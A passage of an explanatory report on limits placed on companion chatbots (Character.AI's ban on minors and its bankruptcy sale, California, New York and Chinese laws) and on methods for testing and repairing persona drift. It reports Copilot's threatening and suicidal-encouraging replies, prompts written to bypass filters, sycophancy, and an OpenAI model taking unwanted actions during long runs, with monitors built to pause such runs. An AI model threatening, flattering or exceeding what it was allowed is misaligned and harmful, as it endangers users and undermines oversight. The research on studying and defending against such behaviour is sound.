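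The parallel with Character.AI is loose. Replika's users were mostly adults who had lost one kind of conversation with a companion that still answered, but differently. Character.AI's minors lost the conversation altogether, though their characters didn't turn into strangers first. If much of the grief comes from the sense that a companion's identity has changed, losing the companion entirely may hurt less. It may also hurt more, since nothing is left to talk to. The Replika research does not show which is more likely, and it did not include children.

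Character.AI did avoid some of Luka's mistakes. It gave users just under four weeks' notice, lowered the daily time limit in steps and let minors still read their old chats. These are sensible precautions for any company withdrawing a companion feature. It is not known whether they worked, because no one seems to have compared teenagers who lost a feature gradually with those who lost it suddenly.

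Some teenagers will also have moved to other chatbots. According to the techyes repost, Character.AI's chief executive said that the company's earlier limits had already led minors to move to less safe platforms. The company has an interest in calling its competitors less safe, but it is plausible that minors moved, because a teenager can paste an old chat into another chatbot and continue with a similar character. A ban by one company therefore reduces minors' use of its own product more than it reduces their use of companion chatbots overall, and the difference could be large.

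Character.AI's monthly users fell from about 20 million when it announced the ban to 12 million a year later, according to the filing that Smalley cites. If minors were 10% of the original total, losing all of them would account for only a quarter of the drop. Either far more of the users were minors than the company reported, or most of the people who left did so for other reasons.

### Bankruptcy and sale

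Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, in its filings, the company counted legal costs as a contributing cause but described the business as unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy therefore shouldn't be attributed solely to the ban or the lawsuits behind it.

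The platform, including its models, accounts and stored chats, was the most valuable asset left to sell. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the package covered more than 21 million accounts in the United States, of which 2.1 million belonged to registered minors. It also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected and asked the court to at least keep children's conversations and other sensitive data out of any sale.

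The ban stopped new conversations but left the old ones on the company's servers, partly so that minors could go on reading them. Keeping the old conversations made the loss of the feature easier for minors, but it also preserved the data for a buyer.

On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm less than three weeks old, as the winner of the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the bid as more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The buyer intends to keep the platform running. The sale includes adults' accounts and chat histories but excludes under-18 users' accounts and associated data.

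Not transferring their accounts to the new owner protects registered minors. Presumably, they will also lose features a second time, because the new owner cannot offer them stories or their old chats without those accounts. The company did not explain what will happen to the data that is not transferred.

The company also did not explain how it decides which accounts belong to minors, so errors in age assurance matter here too. The states told the court that minors had used the platform without adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. Brinsa infers that many children's chats are probably in the archive under adult accounts, and if the age model missed those children, their chats will go to the buyer. Chats that people wrote at 16 may also go to the buyer if those people have since turned 18. The states' objection covers this case because it refers to chats that users created as minors, whatever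 their age today.

The announced sale also includes the AI models. Jones notes that Character.AI's documentation describes training on users' conversations, and that deleting a chat does not remove what a model learned from it. In earlier cases over improperly collected data, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies to destroy the models they had built with that data. The states have asked the bankruptcy court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data from the sale, but the announcement mentions no such exception.

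The ban may not last either, because Character.AI imposed it voluntarily and a new owner could lift it wherever no law requires it. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but Hong reported that the original purchase agreement, for a $10 million bid, placed no limits on how the buyer could use the data. The states argue that nobody may transfer the platform without the safeguards required by their consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of that month.

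## Reminders, time limits and feature bans required by law

A company can't drop a legal requirement as easily as a voluntary ban like Character.AI's. By the end of October 2026, California, New York and China had adopted rules for companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a relationship with a user. New York had passed two laws.

| Law | In force from | Reminder | Limit on time | Features barred | Penalty |
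|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Known minors, every 3 hours | None | Sexual images and direct urging of sexual conduct, for known minors | Users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | All users, at the start and every 3 hours | None | None | Up to $15,000 a day |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | All users, every 2 hours | An optional setting for minors | Virtual partners and relatives, for minors | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or an order to stop the service |
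| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | None | None | Twelve categories, for minors and anyone whose age is unchecked | Up to $25,000 per violation |

### What the reminders require

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, requires reminders only for users whom the company knows to be minors. During a continuing conversation, the company must remind these users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder must be on "by default", which suggests users may be able to turn it off. A teenager who gave a false date of birth gets no reminder unless the company otherwise learns their age.

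New York's 2025 law covers more people but requires less. According to *Nationwide Wave Ahead*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, at the start of a session and at least every three hours of continuous use, users must see a notice that they are talking to an AI. The notice does not have to suggest a break. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

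China's rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and that keep up an emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the final text in full as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 18 requires a reminder to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Under a separate sentence, users who seem to be growing too dependent must see a prominent notice that an AI is writing the replies. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes the two-hour reminder as applying only to these dependent users, but in the full text it applies to everyone.

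OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT before any of these laws took effect. In its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI announced "gentle reminders" during long sessions and promised to keep adjusting when they appear. It did not commit to a fixed interval in the post or give figures on whether people stopped chatting.

A reminder on the screen does not change the model's next reply. The Chinese rules also let a provider deliver the reminder within the dialogue. That text could affect later replies if the software keeps it in the context, but the rules do not require the software to keep it.

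Three hours is also a long time to wait for a reminder. Neither Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing nor the average Character.AI user's two hours a day would trigger one.

### Limits on time

None of the four laws sets a maximum number of hours. Article 14 of the Chinese measures comes closest, requiring providers to build a mode for minors with optional settings that include a time limit. Guardians must also be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. A provider that identifies a user as a minor must switch the service to this mode or take other measures that national rules prescribe.

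This is a usage limit, like Microsoft's 50 turns a day, except that a family can choose the number.

### Bans on features

Article 14 also forbids providers from offering minors a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind. Article 8 prohibits catering to users of any age so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.

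Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk in its service to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records of what it did. In China, restricting a feature can therefore be a legal duty as well as a company's choice.

New York's second law has the longest list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features":

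- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- using health or personal information from more than 12 hours earlier or from any previous session
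- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature
- other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general names them in regulations
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
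- sexually explicit material.

A company may provide these features only to users whose age it has checked by a permitted method and whom it does not know to be minors. It can accept a user's own statement that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. An adult who declines the check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a minor. SB 243 has the opposite default, since its duties to minors apply only once the company knows that a user is a minor.

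The law covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not the maker markets it as a companion. It exempts systems offered solely for (1) customer service, (2) efficiency, research or technical help, or (3) a business's internal use. The first two exemptions apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics, so most general-purpose assistants do not qualify for them.

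The bill text, the Associated Press and Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026) all give 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June 2027 and an approval memo that might change the date, so a company relying on the later date should check the memo first.

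### Why the New York ban reaches the model's behaviour

Character.AI stopped minors from having conversations with its chatbots altogether. S9051B allows those conversations but regulates what the chatbot does "at any point" during them. A company can comply by withdrawing the chatbot from everyone who has not passed an age check. If it wants to keep serving minors, it must change the chatbot's replies.

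An operator can write the prohibitions into the system prompt, check each reply with a filter before the user sees it, or train a separate model for minors. Only the last changes the weights. All three are meant to change what the user reads, whereas the operator can satisfy SB 243's break rule by adding a reminder without changing how the chatbot behaves.

The words "at any point" also make conversational drift a legal problem. A system prompt that forbids flattery may work at turn 1 and have less influence by turn 30, so a company has to test its chatbot late in conversations as well as early. A length cap could help with compliance by preventing late turns, but it would not stop a chatbot from calling itself the user's friend in its first reply.

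Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, considers it unclear whether a single unexpected output could make a company liable. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors and users whose age it has not checked, and 0.1% of them contain flattery. If each of those 1,000 replies counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million a day. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so a court might instead count users or treat the whole feature as a single violation.

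Penalties this large also make a bad reply much worse for the operator than a forced restart, which favours a shorter cap if the rate at which misbehaviour begins is constant or rising.

Unlike the other rules, the rule on personal information limits what may go into the context. It keeps some information from carrying over between sessions, which would weaken a cap, but it can also remove protection. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using what the child said earlier to warn them.

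OpenAI's safety summaries raise the same problem. They contain information about a user's mental health from a previous session, and the list of prohibited features has no exception for using such information to keep someone safe. A company might have to choose between following the text and using the summaries for a minor in New York.

### Whether legal limits change use

China has set a much stricter time limit, though for video games. A 2019 rule restricted players under 18 to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, examined records of more than 7 billion hours of play in China from before and after the rule. They found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common.

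This result gives reason to doubt that reminders would work, because a notice that the user can dismiss is weaker than a rule meant to stop play. But the records did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. The study also covered only one segment of the games industry and did not test the stricter 2021 rule, which limited minors to about three hours of play a week. It is decent evidence that a time limit can fail to reduce heavy use across a whole market, but much weaker evidence that minors ignored the limit.

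Two differences make it risky to apply the result to chatbots. The gaming rule set the hours centrally, while the chatbot rules let families choose them, and parents who pick a limit may be more willing to enforce it. Harm from a chatbot also depends on what it writes, so a child who spends less time with it could still receive the worst reply within the first ten minutes.

Minors can probably evade limits on companion apps in much the same way as they evade limits on games. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that companion apps can use the same identity checks that games use to put young players in a restricted mode, and that minors can get round these checks by registering with an adult's ID or phone number.

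The Chinese measures have visibly changed what companies offer. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-built personas around 15 July 2026, and Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March. The measures did not require companies to remove personas for adults, but they left providers to judge what counts as sustained emotional interaction, and the companies removed the personas while keeping their general assistants.

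Users had ten days' notice before the personas closed. Some mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller apps kept running. The closures on the biggest platforms therefore don't show how much companion use fell overall.

Maoxiang's mode for minors is severely restricted, with only four personas, all of them teachers or homework helpers. But the privacy policy says only that the app "may" require age verification, and otherwise largely relies on the user or a guardian to turn the mode on.

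Companies could test reminders by showing them to a random half of their users. They should measure the total time users spend chatting over several weeks, because someone who stops after a reminder may come back ten minutes later. As with caps, they should report results for the heaviest users separately.

The laws do little to produce evidence of whether their requirements work. California's annual reports, due from July 2027, must count referrals to crisis services and describe the company's protocols for suicidal users. The law doesn't allow them to include anything else, so they won't show whether anyone took a break. China's mandatory safety assessments do cover hours of use and users' ages, which would help, but providers file them with regulators.

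### The arguments over mandated limits

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, mandated time limits and a ban on chatbots for all minors. Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and other cases show a clear need for effective rules, but argues that these measures inconvenience adults, force companies to collect more personal data and cut children off from useful tools. With nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, companies could also face a costly patchwork of requirements.

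ITIF would replace universal age checks with a "child flag". A parent would mark a device as a child's, and its operating system would pass that signal to apps and websites. Adults would not have to prove their age, which is an advantage over New York's approach. But the flag is optional, so a child whose parents never set it would get the adult version of a product.

New York's law partly addresses the privacy objection to age checks, but not the inconvenience to adults. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either doesn't rely on a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

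Ambrose's report wants platforms to offer parents time limits as one of several controls, but it opposes regulation of those limits. It approves of the emphasis on parents in the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. China's optional setting for minors fits the report's position better than its gaming rule did.

The strongest objection to S9051B is the loss of useful tools. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo on an earlier version of the bill, the Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned that the bill could cover an AI tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job" and a mental health tool that asks how the user is feeling. It also argued that lawmakers should first give the 2025 law time to work.

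Those two examples still fit the signed text uncomfortably well. Another, "How can I help you today?", does not, because it is not a question about emotions. The memo also criticized a ban on words such as "I" and "me", which would have affected almost any chatbot, but the signed law omits it.

In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press report, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum made a similar point about vagueness, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company may respond to this uncertainty by making its chatbot cold or refusing to serve minors at all.

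Supporters answer that the harm is too serious to wait. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that interactions with ChatGPT led to his suicide. The case is a good argument for the clauses on self-harm and secrecy, but a weaker one for a ban on personal opinions.

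Instead of banning specific features, a law can impose a duty of care, which obliges a company to take reasonable steps against harm but lets it choose them. California moved in this direction in September 2026 with SB 1119. Brinsa describes the bill as generally requiring "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits. Under such a rule, a company could defend the peanut warning as reasonable, and one stray compliment would probably not be a breach. The weakness is that a company's procedures may be good on paper while its chatbot still behaves badly.

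Just Security argues that a product designed to create emotional dependence can do harm even if it never mentions self-harm, and that adults are at risk as well as children. Relying mainly on parental controls would leave adults, such as a lonely 70-year-old, unprotected. Just Security therefore calls on lawmakers to require companies to treat dependence as a design risk and address it before people are hurt. It acknowledges that the same use may be harmless comfort for one person and dependence for another, so regulators would still face much of the vagueness that concerns New York's critics.

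Technology companies are also trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report. The sponsors of S9051 wrote it in partnership with the state's attorney general, whose office will enforce it, according to *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Common Sense Media fact sheet supporting S9051.

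Which chatbots a bill of this kind restricts depends on its definitions, so they are worth reading before its prohibitions. SB 243 covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and excludes several kinds of product, including some voice assistants. S9051B covers nearly anything that holds a conversation. A small change to either definition could exempt a widely used assistant without changing any of the prohibitions.

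## Checking what remains in the model and repairing it

A limit on conversation length or features does not change the model's weights. If the software also keeps the same sampling method, which is its rule for choosing each word using the probabilities the model computes, the same context should lead to bad replies as often as before. A developer can therefore check what remains by removing the limit, recreating the old contexts and settings, and counting the bad replies.

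### Rerunning the recorded failures

The maker starts with logged conversations that went wrong before the limit was imposed. It cuts each one just before the first bad reply and has the model write the next reply many times. It keeps all the turns before the cut, even if the product now stops at turn 5. The maker can also cut conversations just after the first bad reply to measure how often the model recovers.

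OpenAI does something similar on a large scale before it releases a model. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write a new one. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst forecast was off by a factor of roughly 10. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

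Most of the largest errors came from imperfect copies of the real conditions rather than changes in what people asked. OpenAI established this by also replaying conversations to the model already in use, whose real rates it knew. Anyone testing a limit needs the same control, because a replay can lose whatever triggered the fault. The maker should first confirm that the unrepaired chatbot still fails on the recorded conversations; otherwise, a clean result from the repaired one is little evidence that the repair worked.

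Testing single messages is not enough. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reported how often its Claude models responded appropriately in three tests about suicide and self-harm. In the third, the model had to continue real conversations as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Older Claude models had handled some of these conversations badly.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer test scenarios | Continuing real conversations |
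|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

On single messages, Opus 4.1 was barely worse than the newer models, but it continued only about a third of the real conversations appropriately. The three tests used different material, so conversation length does not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer that tested only first turns would have missed almost all of it.

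Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. That is the right way to find out what remains in the weights, but the maker has to repeat the tests with the system prompt, filters and memory in place to find out what users will encounter.

A model that scores well on one fault may do badly on another. Anthropic also had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected conversations with bad replies this time, but it acknowledged that all the models had a lot of room to improve.

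### What the limit still lets through

The early turns need their own test because users still reach them every day. *ContextEcho* offers a careful method. At 12 points in a long coding session, the researchers copied the conversation and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

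In 17 of 23 models, the answers moved away from the usual assistant style by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The shift was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily. To prevent it, a cap would have to end the session before that point. Having a favourite programming language is harmless, but a harmful fault could follow the same pattern.

A cap in one product also doesn't protect users of other products that use the same model. If Microsoft used the same model for all its business users of Copilot, only those with a paid licence, whose chats had no turn limit, could encounter a fault that appears at turn 40. To test memory, the maker can start a new session with the notes a failed session would have left and check the first few replies.

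If the unrepaired model fails at full length, the fault is still there and the limit is keeping it from users. If it fails within the turns that the limit allows, users are still exposed and need a different remedy. A model that passes may have improved since the incident, because companies often update the model behind a product. But the fault may also be too rare to show up in the number of runs, or depend on something missing from the replay.

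### The threatening Copilot replies of 2024

Outsiders can no longer run this test on the Bing Chat of February 2023. Its system prompt leaked, but the versions of OpenAI's models it ran on are no longer available, according to *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026). A developer that may later want to lift a limit should therefore keep the old weights, system prompt and sampling settings.

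The next best evidence is that similar behaviour appeared later, in February 2024. Users of Copilot, as Microsoft now called the chatbot, posted hostile replies it had given to two kinds of message. In one, the user claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot not to use emojis, saying they would cause extreme pain. Davalos and Bass (2024) reported in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that Copilot used an emoji, apologised, did it three more times and then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. A Digital Trends reporter who had assumed that such posts were fake tried the prompt and got similarly unsettling replies.

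The other message complained about Copilot's supposed new name, "SupremacyAGI", and about a legal duty to worship it. In a reply quoted by Windows Central, Copilot answered in that role, citing a "Supremacy Act of 2024" and threatening to hunt the user down with drones and cyborgs. The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024) also reported that specific prompts like this one set off the threats.

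Microsoft called the persona "an exploit, not a feature", according to *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona*. Microsoft told Bloomberg that the behaviour was limited to a few prompts written to bypass its safety systems, and that it had strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts. The OECD's entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), gives the same cause.

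This explanation fits SupremacyAGI well, since the user supplied the name, the law and the worship. It fits poorly with the case of Colin Fraser, a data scientist who asked Copilot whether he should end it all. Copilot first replied that he had a lot to live for, but a few sentences later it suggested that he might not. Davalos and Bass quote Fraser as saying there wasn't "anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about his method.

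The emoji replies may have been drift within a single reply. Everything the model has written so far in a reply is part of the context for the next word, so after a few emojis, the context showed a chatbot that kept hurting someone who had begged it to stop. A cruel explanation was then a natural continuation. This is a guess, but it would explain why the replies got worse as they went on. Microsoft's announced remedy, stronger filters, would not change the model's weights, so a differently worded message could still produce the same kind of reply if the filters failed to recognise it.

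### Leftover, learned or new

Copilot's hostility may have been a leftover disposition that survived in the same weights or in weights developed from them. A later model may also have learned the Sydney persona from published transcripts, or Microsoft may have been using a different model that happened to have a similar fault.

Learning from transcripts is the best explanation for some later cases outside Microsoft. About a year and a half after Bing Chat's launch, Gwern Branwen noted reports of Sydney-like personas in Copilot and in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, a set of comments on AI risk. The most striking samples came from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Branwen was not surprised, because Meta had collected a great deal of web text, which would have included many Sydney conversations, and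 the base model had no further training to hide the persona. The Claude and Llama models had their own weights, so nothing could have been left over in them from Bing Chat.

Milička and Bednářová tested how well later models can play Sydney. They had 12 models write 4,536 fables with no system prompt, the original Bing prompt or just the words "You are Sydney". The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because its sampling method was badly set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such sampling problem, wrote in the same repetitive style when told it was Sydney. If it learned this style from transcripts, then a quirk of Microsoft's software became part of a character that another company's model could play. But this is a single example, and chatbots often write in parallel phrases anyway.

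Training text about AI can also change how a model behaves under its own name. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added documents about misbehaving AIs until they made up about 1% of a model's training text. Misaligned answers rose from 45% to 51% on one set of questions. Adding documents in which AIs behaved well cut the rate to 9%. Published transcripts may therefore make later models slightly worse, but adding good examples seems to be a stronger remedy than worrying about the bad ones.

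A maker with access to its models can usually tell these explanations apart. If a model becomes hostile when told it is Sydney but not when given an invented name, it has probably learned the persona. A model whose training data ended before February 2023 almost certainly did not learn it from the famous conversations. If the old weights also fail on the new prompts, and the new model was built from them, it probably inherited the disposition.

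The public evidence doesn't settle whether Copilot still had Sydney's fault. SupremacyAGI resembles a stock film villain and has little of Sydney's wounded affection, so role-play prompted by the user is probably enough to explain it. The emoji replies and Fraser's case suggest a real fault in the model, but they don't establish whether it was the same one.

### Holding the model near its normal persona

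Activation capping acts on the model's internal state while it writes. Lu and colleagues, who had found a direction in the models' activations that tracks how close a reply is to the normal assistant persona, used that direction to stop the models from drifting too far. At each of several layers, or stages of the computation, the software applies this formula:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

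*h* is the list of activations at that layer, *v* is the assistant direction, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along it, and *τ* is the threshold. If *v* has length 1, the threshold is 10 and the position is 4, the formula adds 6 units in the assistant direction. If the position is 12, the formula changes nothing. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum for how assistant-like the activations can be.

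Lu and colleagues set the threshold close to the assistant's average position. They applied the formula to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then tried 1,100 combinations, each pairing a harmful question with a prompt telling the model to play a character likely to answer it. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

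This is a large effect but far from a complete repair. Without capping, prompts of this kind succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the models in the study, so a 60% reduction would still leave more than a quarter of the prompts working. Lu and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same tests, so capping may work somewhat less well on new prompts.

Lu and colleagues' replays of long conversations are more relevant to a maker deciding whether to lift a length cap. In one of the original conversations, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama had encouraged a user who wanted to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages with activation capping on, Qwen answered more cautiously, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. These are only a few conversations, and a real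 user would have responded differently to the better replies.

Capping does not change the model's weights, so the fault returns when someone turns the capping off. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from another developer usually lacks.

Run-time methods for steering a model may become less effective as a conversation gets longer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested several such methods for keeping a small Qwen model on a given concept for 20 turns, and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. One established method fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck in repetition. The paper's own method fell from 93% to 80%, and an ordinary system prompt fell from 91% to 71%. The paper did not test activation capping, and staying on a concept is different from staying harmless,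 but anyone using such a method should test it late in long conversations.

### Reminding the model while it runs

Changing a model's context is easier than changing its activations, and Microsoft's tagging of speakers in Bing Chat was an early example. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages (14 turns) each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) talking to a friend about school. Every four messages, four AI judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54.

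Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models dropped the role. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Sending these reminders only after detecting drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

In the best method, a separate model compared the recent messages with the early ones, identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong, and wrote a short instruction for the next reply. This slowed the decline by 87%, so monitoring helped much more with deciding what to correct than when to correct it. The average score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

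The 87% is probably higher than a chatbot maker could expect, because the corrections targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. The study was also about keeping a model in an unusual role, whereas Bing's chatbot left its ordinary one, so the same instructions might not have kept Sydney polite.

*ContextEcho* tested a single reminder in coding sessions, a short exchange that restated the model's identity and demonstrated the right kind of answer. The reminder restored the normal style in nearly all the models measured, and the effect did not detectably fade over the periods tested. But comparisons with placebo exchanges suggested that much of the effect came from interrupting the conversation, regardless of the interruption's content. If so, some products could get part of the benefit of a restart without deleting anything.

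### Safety summaries and further training

OpenAI's safety summaries, notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, also work through the context. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. The summaries don't change the model's weights, although the training that accompanied them does.

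OpenAI measured its gains of 52% (harm to others) and 39% (suicide and self-harm) on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, but did not give the starting rates. A 52% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 50% to 76%, or from 20% to about 30%, which would still leave most replies unsafe. OpenAI also did not separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the training, so a company that copied only the notes could not expect the same gains.

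The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note about a suicidal or violent user could affect several later conversations. OpenAI found that users in ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

Further training can also repair a specific fault in the weights. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all the guidance conversations, the rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic identified the ways people pushed back, wrote artificial relationship conversations that included them, and trained its next models on those conversations.

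Anthropic then gave the new models real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. This is close to the right test for a repaired model, because it starts from known failures. But many things change between two models, and Anthropic did not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

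### When the product has to run for a long time

Some products exist to do long tasks, so a cap would defeat their purpose. One of the coding sessions in *ContextEcho* lasted 1,242 turns. A 30-turn cap would have split it into 42 sessions, and the model would have lost its knowledge of the task at each restart. When the researchers had models continue the same work, those with the long history used their software tools more accurately than those without it.

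OpenAI faced this problem with an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests did not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, which is a feature restriction for everyone, and worked on the model and its safeguards before letting anyone use it again.

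OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them, which changed the weights. It also built a monitor that follows the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it.

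Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though the company gave no rates, and it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In the replays, the model still attempted some unwanted actions after the repairs, so safety still depended partly on the monitor. OpenAI restored only limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. That is encouraging, but a few weeks of restricted use can't rule out rare failures.

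### When to lift a limit

A maker can lift a limit once the repaired chatbot, tested without that limit, gives bad replies at a rate below a threshold the maker chose in advance. The test has to use the kind of context in which the old chatbot failed. Five conditions make such a result trustworthy.

1. The old chatbot still fails on the recorded conversations when the maker reruns them without the limit.
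2. The repaired chatbot stays below the chosen rate on similar conversations that nobody used to build or adjust the repair. It does so for each kind of fault, and at every length that users will be able to reach.
3. It remains useful in long ordinary conversations, since a chatbot that refused everything would satisfy the second condition.
4. It passes with the product's real system prompt, search results and memory. If the repair acts only while the model runs, the limit comes back whenever that repair is switched off.
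5. When a small random group of users gets the chatbot without the limit, the rate of bad replies is close to the forecast.

If the repaired chatbot gives no bad replies in 300 different test conversations, its true failure rate in such conversations could still be about 1%. If 1 in 1,000 real conversations is of this kind, up to 1 in 100,000 of all conversations would go wrong, or 20 a day for a product with 2 million conversations daily. Replays can also be inaccurate. An error as large as OpenAI's typical one would raise the figure to 30 a day, and one as large as its worst would raise it to 200. Rerunning the same 300 conversations many times would not lower these figures much, because it would add no new conversations to the test.

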